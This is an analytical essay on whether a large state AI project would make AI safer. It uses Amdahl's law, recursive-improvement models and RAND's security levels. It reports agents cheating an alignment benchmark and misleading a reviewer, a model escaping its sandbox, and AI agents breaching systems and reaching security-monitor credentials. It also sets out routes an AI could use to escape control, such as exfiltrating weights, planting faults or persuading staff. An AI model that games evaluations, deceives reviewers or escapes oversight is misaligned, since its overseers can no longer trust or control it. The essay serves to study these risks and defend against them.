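The doubt about the 40 scientists is a doubt about the surface area of alignment research. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program runs on several processors, gives a simple way to see the effect:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here *p* is the share of the work that people can divide, and *s* is how many times larger the resources become. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before.

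| Resources | Speed-up if 60% is divisible | Speed-up if 90% is divisible |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 times | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 10 times | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| 100 times | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| Unlimited | 2.5 | 10 |

Suppose that 60% of safety research and 90% of capability research can be split among teams working in parallel, and that each field has ten years of work left at its present pace. If a state gives both ten times the resources, the capability work takes 1.9 years and the safety work takes 4.6. The two would have finished together without the extra resources, but now the capable system arrives 2.7 years before anyone knows how to make it safe.

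These percentages are only an illustration, and swapping them would reverse the result. Safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes alignment problems as often "fuzzier" than capability problems, so it is harder to tell whether a solution has worked. Testing whether a model writes better code can take minutes, while testing whether it stays honest over several days of independent work takes several days. Researchers may need many of these longer tests to catch a rare fault.

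However, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that the field has far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them, which suggests that it could absorb many more researchers before running out of separate tasks. Some parts of capability work also can't be shortened much with more money, such as the smaller trial runs before a very large one. The formula is optimistic about both kinds of research because it assumes that newcomers are as good as existing researchers and that coordinating them takes no time or effort.

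### Automated alignment researchers

If AI systems can do alignment research, a shortage of human researchers matters less. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model stood in for people who may one day have to supervise systems smarter than they are. Scores ranged from 0, meaning the strong model did no better than its teacher, to 1, meaning it did as well as it could.

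Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in another five days, for about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics tasks they hadn't worked on, but only 0.47 on coding tasks. It produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. When Anthropic did not give the copies different starting points, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

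In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran a broader test, described in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The test covered ten failures, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (disguised harmful requests). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read a survey of earlier research, propose a training method and write it up. Once a monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents never saw the test questions, and the scoring program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

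The agents found improvements for all ten failures. According to Anthropic, these improvements closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also helped on a benchmark that Chen and colleagues hid from the agents, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight human safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In Anthropic's most striking comparison, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, averaged over several runs, while six people's proposals averaged 20%. But Claude's best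 method was only 20% better than the best human one.

Chen and colleagues also tried having a weaker model align a stronger one, which is closer to what a state project would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The score covers only the ten failures in the study, so Sonnet 5 didn't necessarily achieve nearly as much as Anthropic's normal alignment training overall.

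These results apply only to failures that researchers already know how to measure, because the agents need a benchmark and some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built one. The experiment also did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight cases they tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. The monitor that caught them was another copy of Opus 4.8, and Anthropic warned that future models might not reveal their intentions in their written reasoning as Opus 4.8 tended to.

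An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, not counting the training chips, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. If their hours were equally productive, the same budget would buy 37 times as many from agents. By Amdahl's law, this would give a 2.4-fold speedup for research that is 60% divisible, only slightly more than a tenfold increase would, and an 8-fold speedup for research that is 90% divisible. Cheap automated researchers would therefore widen the gap in the earlier example if capability teams used them too. Anthropic expects that the main bottleneck in alignment may shift from having ideas to checking results, so a state project might do better to spend its money on long, expensive tests than on more proposals.

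### Present safety budgets and how a project could change them

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that the public should be able to follow three things, including the allocation of compute. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported that 6% to 12% of the company's compute went to safety monitoring. EconoTimes applied the 12% figure to research that AI carries out, so Scripps News may have combined two separate figures.

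Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its compute costs. This figure covers the monitoring of models and is not a share of research. The company had also promised to devote at least 20% of its compute to safety. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, reaffirmed the promise after former OpenAI safety researcher Jan Leike claimed that the company had not kept it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

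Figures for staff are vaguer. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that by the end of November 2026, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the highest overall grade in its index, a C+, and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Anthropic's 6% may well be more than most developers spend.

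Merging the developers would increase safety research only if the merged project also gave it a larger share of compute. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together used compute equivalent to 4.5 million H100 chips, and that OpenAI divided its own compute about evenly between research and serving customers. If all three split their compute the same way and gave 6% of their research compute to safety, safety research would get the equivalent of about 135,000 H100s. A merged project that kept to 6% would provide the same amount, but raising the share to 20% would increase it to about 450,000 with the same chips.

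A state project could avoid the problem in the Amdahl example by dividing its money unequally. Suppose it gives safety research ten times its starting resources and capability research two and a half times. Both then go 2.2 times faster, so neither falls behind. Starting from a split of 6 units for safety and 94 for capability, the project would need 60 and 235. The total would roughly triple, and safety's share would rise to about 20%. Merging the developers might give the project three times the resources of the largest one.

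If 60% of safety research can be divided among people working in parallel, extra resources can make it at most 2.5 times faster. Capability research reaches that speedup when its resources triple. Beyond that point, no safety budget is large enough for safety research to keep pace, so the project would have to start it earlier or hold capability research back.

Companies have shown that they can hold back, at least briefly. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August 2026 OpenAI paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Anthropic later delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had prompted it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*,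 the company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei considered six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The gap in the Amdahl example was 2.7 years, more than twenty times as long as six weeks.

### Research that needs the dangerous system

Holding capability back could also slow safety research, because some of that research requires a dangerous system to study. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued in Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* that staying at the frontier allows the company to do empirical safety research. He was defending its decision to drop a promise to pause, so the argument served Anthropic's interests, though it may still be correct.

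The automated research gives some evidence that safety methods developed on small models may not work on larger ones. The best method from April worked well on small models but made no clear difference to a production model. The August methods did carry over to larger models, but most of the experiments started from models with only 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small by frontier standards. Chen and colleagues also warn that some failures are too minor in weak models to be worth measuring but could become dangerous in stronger ones.

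Still, plenty of safety research can go ahead without the most dangerous system. Researchers can test monitoring on weaker models that they have trained to misbehave, improve security, and build the slow evaluations needed for later models. For the rest, they need a model slightly more capable than the last one and enough time to study it, so developers don't have to build the next model as fast as they can.

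A state project could have an advantage over companies because it could train a model, leave it unreleased and study it for a year before the next scale-up. A company that did this would lose revenue and perhaps its place in the market. Hammond's plan to use the same freedom from commercial pressure to go far beyond existing models is riskier, because researchers would meet many new failures at once in a system they had little practice handling.

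### Safety research that speeds up capability

Some safety research also makes models more capable. The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model to produce answers that human raters prefer. Alignment researchers did much to develop it as a way to make models follow human intentions, and it then helped turn language models into popular commercial products.

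The April experiment could likewise advance both safety and capabilities. Its score measured how much of a strong model's ability a weak teacher could bring out. Researchers could use a method that worked across many fields both to supervise systems smarter than themselves and to train models on any task where good answers are hard to check. Anthropic suggested using such methods to improve automated researchers. The software around those automated researchers would need little change to search for higher capability scores instead of safety scores.

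People can also move between safety and capability work. According to Mathur, the employees Anthropic moved to safety came mainly from the teams working on reinforcement learning, pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) and inference (running finished models). This makes it easier for a project to expand its safety staff quickly, but it can just as easily move them back to capability work when it is in a hurry.

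The overlap between safety and capability research weakens the case for a large safety budget, but more for some kinds of work than others. Security, monitoring and tests for dangerous abilities do little directly to make a model more capable, and they are what operators most need in order to see what a system is doing and stop it. Alignment research that makes a model more useful is harder to justify on safety grounds alone, since companies already have a commercial reason to pay for it. A state project that spent its extra money on work with little commercial value would add more to safety and speed up its own capability research less. Even this work speeds up capability research indirectly, because a developer with good monitoring will be more willing to let its models do AI research.

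## Why more resources might raise the ability a system needs to improve itself

The LessWrong post claimed that a state project's AI would have to be more capable before it could improve itself explosively, but it didn't explain why. A relation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes it possible to work out when that would be true:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

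Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more capable, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. If optimisation power doubles while recalcitrance stays the same, the system improves twice as fast. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, asked why the rate of improvement should simply be optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. The relation is probably more reliable for predicting the direction of change than for forecasting dates.

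The effort can come from people or from the system itself. Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point after which a system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Before crossover, people supply most of the effort, so progress mostly stops if they stop working. After it, each improvement strengthens the system that is doing most of the improving. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) describes a model of Bostrom's in which a system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

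Ordinary tools are far from crossover, even when their makers use them. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. A product that organised everything the staff did and thought about would have a much larger effect.

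A large project might raise the ability a system needs for crossover (the "bar") because the system must out-work more people. It might also raise the bar because its staff have already found the easy improvements.

### Out-working the makers

Suppose N researchers are improving a system, and the project runs M copies of it to help them. If each copy does as much useful research as q people, the copies together do the work of M × q people. Crossover comes when M × q = N, or q = N/M.

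| Project | Researchers (N) | Copies (M) | Bar (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 5 times the researchers | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.50 |
| 5 times the researchers and 5 times the compute | 5,000 | 50,000 | 0.10 |
| 2 times the researchers and 10 times the compute | 2,000 | 100,000 | 0.02 |

If a project has 1,000 researchers and runs 10,000 copies of its system, the system reaches crossover when each copy does a tenth as much work as a researcher. Hiring 4,000 more researchers raises that threshold to half as much, which fits the LessWrong post's argument. But if the project also buys enough compute to run five times as many copies, the threshold returns to a tenth. It rises only if skilled labour grows faster than the compute used to run the copies.

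A state can add chips more easily than researchers, so this condition is a problem for the argument. In the earlier four-way merger, staff and compute would both grow 2.5-fold if everyone joined, and the bar would stay at 0.1. If half of the smaller developers' researchers refused, staff would grow only 1.75-fold and the bar would fall to 0.07.

The bar is probably falling at private companies too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that total staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year, while their stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If a constant share of the chips runs copies, the bar falls by 9% to 39% a year. Software improvements make it fall faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to run a model of a given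 ability halves about every six months, so the same chips can run about four times as many copies after a year. Together, the two trends multiply M by about 13 a year. A project would have to expand its research staff about thirteenfold every year to keep the bar constant, although newer models that need more compute per copy would reduce that figure somewhat.

The formula leaves out at least one factor that supports the argument. Copies of one model tend to think alike, so the ten-thousandth copy may add much less than the first. Suppose the copies' joint contribution grows only as the 0.8 power of their number, while people's contributions simply add up. Ten thousand copies then count as about 1,600, and the bar for 1,000 researchers is 0.63. With five times the researchers and five times the compute, it rises to 0.87. A project whose researchers and compute grew at the same rate would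 therefore have a higher bar, but only if copies duplicate one another's work more than people do. The copies of Claude in Anthropic's April experiment did tend to settle on similar ideas, but giving them different starting points is an easy remedy, and large groups of people duplicate work as well.

Some research may also be too hard for weak copies, however many are run. If a project depends on good judgement about which experiments to run, ten copies with a tenth of a researcher's judgement can't replace one good researcher. The level of ability a system needs to improve itself would then depend on the hardest task that its copies can't avoid, and hiring more people would hardly change that level.

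A developer also chooses how many copies to run, since it can use its chips to run AI researchers, run experiments or train the next model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. But this split can change quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

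A project could also raise its bar by running fewer copies. If the project in the example ran 1,000 copies instead of 10,000, its bar would rise from 0.1 to 1, a larger increase than it would get from hiring four thousand researchers. Its research would be slower, and a medium-sized company could do the same without any state money.

### Outside research and secrecy

Crossover compares a system's work with everyone else's, and some of the people who improve a system work elsewhere. Academics publish training methods, other companies reveal what works by releasing products, and programmers maintain the free software that every developer uses. If outside research worth W researchers reaches the project, the formula becomes:

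q = (N + W) / M

Suppose W is 4,000. The original project, with 1,000 researchers and 10,000 copies, then has a bar of 0.5. Multiplying its researchers by five raises the bar only to 0.9, because most of the help already came from outside the project.

Secrecy, unlike added resources, lowers the bar. A secret project can still read other people's papers, but outsiders can't correct or extend work they can't see. If the government classified the whole field, outsiders might have to stop publishing too. If W fell from 4,000 to 1,000, the original project's bar would drop from 0.5 to 0.2. Even if a project that secret had five times the researchers and compute, its bar would be only 0.12.

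Secrecy doesn't necessarily make a system improve faster. Losing outside help slows research at first, but it also leaves the system with less human effort to overtake. *Superintelligence 6* compares two projects that are each a tenth the size of the world and initially grow at the same pace. One supplies all its own inputs, so it is at crossover from the start and enters runaway growth much sooner and more abruptly. The other relies on the world and reaches crossover only once it is as large as the world. A commenter added that the outside world can improve too, which would keep raising the crossover point, so an AI could in principle far exceed humans before reaching it.

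The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated online in 2008 whether a single AI project could suddenly get far ahead of everyone else, and the size of W was one of their main disagreements. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), which collects their posts, starts with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company plans to spend millions on a set of tools that improve one another, keep the main improvements secret and emerge when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

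Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. It foresaw much of what was coming long before others did, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. A small team can't supply them all, even if its few big ideas are good.

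Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools did too little to help people improve the tools themselves. He put most weight on how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself, and on how much each success helps with the next. Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that people have never been able to use the profits of science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could buy or steal more hardware and rewrite its own algorithms, so he expected its growth to be much steeper.

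Neither view gives much support to the idea that a state project's size would hold a system back. If Hanson is right, the wider economy already does so. If its contribution is worth, say, a million researchers, increasing N from 1,000 to 5,000 raises the ability a system needs by only 0.4%. If Yudkowsky is right, requiring five times the ability may delay crossover only briefly, because a steeply improving system will soon reach that level.

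Hanson also listed conditions that let one competitor finish far ahead of the others, including large differences in resources, few information leaks, and legal barriers to sharing designs. A Manhattan-style project would create all of these on purpose. When private developers copy one another and hire one another's staff, it is harder for any one of them to get far ahead, although their rivalry may be dangerous for other reasons.

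### Whether the easy improvements are gone

The argument can also rest on recalcitrance, meaning how hard a system is to improve. A well-funded project has probably tried the obvious ideas before its system can do research. The system then has to find improvements that thousands of capable people missed, so it must be more capable to make the same progress as a system in a less well-funded project.

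There is plenty of evidence that research gets harder as a field uses up its best ideas. According to Thorstad, the semiconductor industry's research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry sustained Moore's law, the observation that hardware capacity doubles about every two years, by putting vastly more labour and money into the work. Drug companies produced more than forty approved drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. If AI research follows the same pattern, a project that has already done more of it leaves its system with harder problems to solve.

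*Superintelligence 6* makes a similar objection to fast improvement in general. It argues that a project would probably have used the gains from reading the whole internet or buying more hardware while its system was still below human level. Bostrom had suggested that these gains might let a human-level AI improve quickly. A commenter replied that a human-level system could also earn or steal new resources, but conceded that this would matter more for nine men in a basement than for a government-funded Manhattan project. A system in the basement might increase its hardware a thousandfold, but if a state project already controls half of a country's AI chips, its system could at most double its share.

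However, a project with a lot of compute can reach the same capability with less efficient software. Cunningham and colleagues treat a model's capability as depending on its training compute multiplied by its software efficiency. Suppose an early system needs this product to be 10,000. A private developer with 10 units of compute needs a software efficiency of 1,000, while a state project with 100 units needs only 100. If the highest possible efficiency is 100,000, the private system can improve its software by a factor of 100 and the state system by a factor of 1,000. The state project reaches the required capability sooner and leaves more of the easy improvements for its system to find.

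These numbers are invented, but earlier leading models did leave room for large software gains. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the cost of training a model to the level of GPT-2 by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. An AI that could make such improvements in months could become much more capable without new chips.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines an older argument in which cheap hardware also arrives before the software. Several prominent researchers had predicted that computers would pass the processing power of the human brain within a few decades, and that people would probably write the software for human-level AI within two decades after that. If hardware kept doubling every two years during a twenty-year wait, the same money would buy about a thousand times as much of it. The first working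 program could then run in about a thousand times as many copies as the same money would have allowed at the start. In terms of the formula, M would jump and the bar would be about a thousandth as high. A state that bought a huge number of chips while its researchers were still looking for the right methods would create this situation deliberately.

A commenter in the reading group discussion *Superintelligence 6* estimated that engineers often make early software a thousand times faster, and that a government could add another factor of a thousand by buying hardware. Together, these gains would multiply an AI's effective power by a million within about two years, without the AI doing any of the work. The group's organiser asked where the figures came from and why nobody would have made the improvements earlier. The commenter replied that the figures came mostly from experience with databases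 and other programs, and did not guarantee them.

A state project would make a system harder to improve if it put most of its extra money into people who refine the software, and might make it easier if it mainly bought chips. The effect depends on the ratio of skilled labour to compute, as does the number of people a system has to outwork.

### Why a higher bar may not mean more time or safety

Even if a state project raises the bar for self-improvement, its system could reach that bar sooner than a private system would reach its own lower one. If a private system would take three years, a state system with a bar twice as high that improves three times as fast would take two. The state project gains time only if it raises the bar by a larger factor than it speeds up progress.

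It is hard to say how much a large budget would speed up progress. *Superintelligence 6* points to renewable energy, where government funding rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis, but measures of technical progress responded surprisingly little. A commenter contrasted this with genome sequencing, where several technical options were available when the Human Genome Project increased funding, and costs fell quickly. AI in 2026 looks more like genome sequencing, since adding compute has improved models fairly reliably.

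A larger project also moves faster at crossover, when the system contributes as much to its own improvement as the people do. Total effort is then twice the human effort, so a project with five times as many researchers has five times the total effort. If recalcitrance is the same, its system improves five times as fast, and operators who notice a problem at that point have a fifth of the time to respond before the system reaches any given higher level.

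A higher bar could make the system harder to oversee. By definition, an early system can do most of the work of AI research, so it is close to crossover however high the bar is. Raising the bar from 0.1 to 0.5 means that each copy is five times as productive at crossover. A researcher can usually check the work of an assistant who contributes a tenth as much as they do, but one who contributes half as much or more may make changes that the researcher doesn't understand, and could be better at hiding a fault.

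A low ability requirement creates its own problem, because crossover then comes from many weak copies that no one can watch individually. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An automated monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. At that scale, operators have to rely on other AI systems to see what their agents are doing, and the quality of those monitors may matter more for control than the level of ability required.

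People could stay in control after crossover. The Decoder describes a future Anthropic considers possible, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 and the people still decide what to work on. AI would do at least 99% of the work, so these companies would be well past crossover. Whether their people were really in charge would depend on how much of that work they could check, and human review of code is already a bottleneck at Anthropic.

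### How close crossover was in 2026

The most direct measure so far is Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which grades the company's AI research on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator on more than 90% of the work, but it did not work without people in any of the areas Anthropic measured.

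The index describes how independently Claude works on different tasks, not how much each task improves the next model, so its figures don't put Claude 26% or 52% of the way to crossover. If people keep the most important decisions, Claude might lead a quarter of the work and contribute much less than a quarter of the progress. It could also contribute more through the tasks on which it only collaborates. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions two further weaknesses: companies have no standard method for such measurements, and Anthropic used AI systems to evaluate work that AI had produced.

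The number of agents gives a rough idea of how low the threshold could already be. If 3,000 people were doing the same work as Anthropic's 30,000 agents, and outside research contributed nothing, crossover would come when each agent was worth a tenth of a researcher. If outside research contributed as much as another 12,000 people, each agent would need to be worth half a researcher. The figures of 3,000 and 12,000 are guesses, and no one has published a reliable estimate of how much an average agent contributes.

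Surveys suggest that AI helps researchers a good deal, but not that it does most of their research. Cunningham and colleagues cite one in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and they also cite Anthropic's figure of about 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview. These are people's own estimates, and a more productive researcher still has to wait for experiments to finish. The paper also cites an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If the pace of research grows as the cube root of labour, in line with that share, making every researcher four times as productive would speed up research by a factor of only about 1.6.

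Crossover alone also isn't enough to make progress speed up. A system could do nearly all the research and still improve more and more slowly because good ideas run out. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with the Chicago Pile, the reactor that was the LessWrong post's model for a weak and manageable first AI. Its builders added layers of uranium to raise k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron led to. With k below 1, the reaction died away, but at 1.0006 it sustained itself and doubled every two minutes until the builders shut it down after 28 minutes.

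The pile was manageable mainly because the physicist Enrico Fermi understood it. He had calculated which layer would start the reaction, and he knew the reaction would grow slowly only because some neutrons were released after a delay. Without that delay, the same k would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. No one can yet make such a calculation for an AI. Making a pile larger also brought it closer to a self-sustaining reaction, so the example gives little reason to think a larger AI project would be safer. Yudkowsky himself warned against treating the pile as an analogy for AI.

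Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate something similar to k. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the human researchers and the compute stayed the same, and multiplied three quantities:

- how much software efficiency improves when research effort grows by 1% (they assumed about 1%)
- how much more research effort a developer gets from a more capable model
- how strongly capability responds to software efficiency (about 6.5 in their units)

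Progress accelerates by itself only if the product is greater than 1, so the unknown middle quantity has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, would therefore have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since developers launched coding agents was 9%. That gives a product of about 0.6, so each gain leads to another about 60% as large, and the effect dies away. They stress that the estimate is very uncertain and that the 9% seems to be rising.

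This calculation depends on how the project divides its money, not on the project's size. Cunningham and colleagues show that the middle quantity depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. They multiply this share by a factor between 0.15 and 0.3, which represents how much a better model is worth compared with more copies. With a factor of 0.3, the share would have to reach about half of all research spending for progress to accelerate by itself. With 0.15, even the whole budget wouldn't be enough. The factor comes from old estimates, so these limits could be quite wrong. But if a state multiplied every part of a company's research budget by ten, the shares would stay the same, and the project would be no further from self-sustaining progress unless it spent proportionally more on people or experiments.

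Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stop. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. Even if they reduced the compute it needs to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably be better at tasks whose results are quick to check, such as making a model run faster, than at designing a new kind of model.

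Forethought looked at a later stage, when AI can do all of AI research. It expected that developers could soon run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If they could run 100 copies for each person, crossover would come when each copy could do a hundredth of a researcher's work, long before full automation. Forethought also found that software had probably improved faster than the research effort behind it had grown. In its model, fully automated research would therefore accelerate even without new chips, and dramatically more capable systems might follow within months. The two main obstacles are that a fixed stock of chips limits the number of experiments and that training a new model can take months. Forethought thought more efficient software might ease both. A state project would have more chips for experiments than any single company, so its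 resources could remove the first obstacle at this stage.

Outsiders can't easily check how close any developer is to building a system that can improve itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. METR, which evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. A state project without domestic rivals would have less commercial reason to hide such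 evidence, but it would also have a military reason to hide all of it.

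## Why more resources might make escape harder

Step 4 of the argument is that a richer project's system would have to be more capable before it could escape. To escape for good, a system would have to leave its developer's machines, find other hardware to run on, and keep running after people started looking for it. People could stop it at any of these stages, so modest improvements at each can together make escape much less likely. A system with an even chance of getting past each stage has a 1 in 8 chance of a lasting escape, and halving each chance reduces that to 1 in 64. These figures are probably too optimistic, because they treat the three chances as independent. A system that is good at breaking into computers would be better both at leaving and at taking over hardware elsewhere.

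### What a state could add

A state could make it harder for a system to escape by training and running it at an isolated site. Companies have trouble doing this because they sell access to their models online. A project with no customers could keep its best model off the internet. It could also vet its staff, since any of them might help a system escape because they were bribed, because the system deceived them, or because they thought it deserved to be free.

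To keep an escaped system from finding hardware, the state could require cloud companies to check who their customers are, report large workloads that nobody can explain, and switch machines off on demand. These orders would apply only at home, although allies might issue similar ones. If a copy did start running abroad, intelligence agencies that already watch foreign networks could help find it, whereas a company could only ask others to look.

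However, only the isolated site and the vetted staff depend on who builds the system. A government could use its agencies and its power over cloud companies just as well against a system that had escaped from a private laboratory. A state project's secrecy might also weaken the response. OpenAI disclosed its part in a July 2026 break-in one day after tracing the attack to its own AI agents, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Officials running a classified project might hesitate to tell the owners of thousands of computers what to look for.

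### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) draws on interviews with about 30 experts, lists 38 ways to steal model weights, and defines a widely used scale of five security levels, based on the attackers each level should stop. Each level includes all the requirements of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
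| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls and ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tightly controlled access to weights, a programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
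| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, highly trusted suppliers, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. Some of that help would be knowledge a company can't buy. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that plans its defences from published cases may therefore prepare for the wrong attacks.

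The experts disagreed most about the top security levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer limits access to perhaps a few dozen staff, which others considered unnecessary or impractical.

Since then, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has begun to turn the highest level into specific requirements for AI data centres. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, proposes a national sprint to reach that level. A government could in principle run such a sprint to benefit private developers, without building any AI models itself.

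### Keeping thieves out and keeping a system in

RAND's security levels are about theft, and a building that keeps thieves out may not keep an AI system in. Unlike a thief, who starts outside or is one of a limited number of employees, the system is already inside, and its operators want it to work. An early system does most of the work of AI research, so it needs access to code, experiments and chips, and perhaps to its own weights. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a few dozen people should have that kind of access, but an early system could run as tens of thousands of copies, and background checks would not help against them.

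Some of the measures hinder both people trying to steal a model's weights and a model trying to copy them out itself. One is a hardware limit on outgoing data, which slows copying because weights are very large files. If the weights take up 5 terabytes and the hardware lets out 1 megabyte a second, copying them takes about 58 days. A project without outside customers could set the limit low, whereas a company with millions of users has to let out far more data. RAND's experts were also divided on this measure. Some called it incredibly useful, while others said it would not work and would seriously hamper legitimate use.

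A limit on outgoing data doesn't stop a system from misusing access it already has. It could plant a fault in code that staff then install, or persuade an employee to do something on its behalf. It could also use the security system against its operators. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that during the July break-in, OpenAI's agents also got into the company's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

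### Gladstone AI's study of a national project

In April 2025 Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a consultancy that works on AI and national security, published *America's Superintelligence Project*, a year-long study of how a US superintelligence project could work. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals, data-centre builders and former state hackers, and toured a large AI data centre with former special forces operators. They withheld many details from the published version, and most of the people they quote are anonymous, so outsiders can check only part of the study. They also treat superintelligence as a weapon that America must build first, which may affect how they weigh the dangers.

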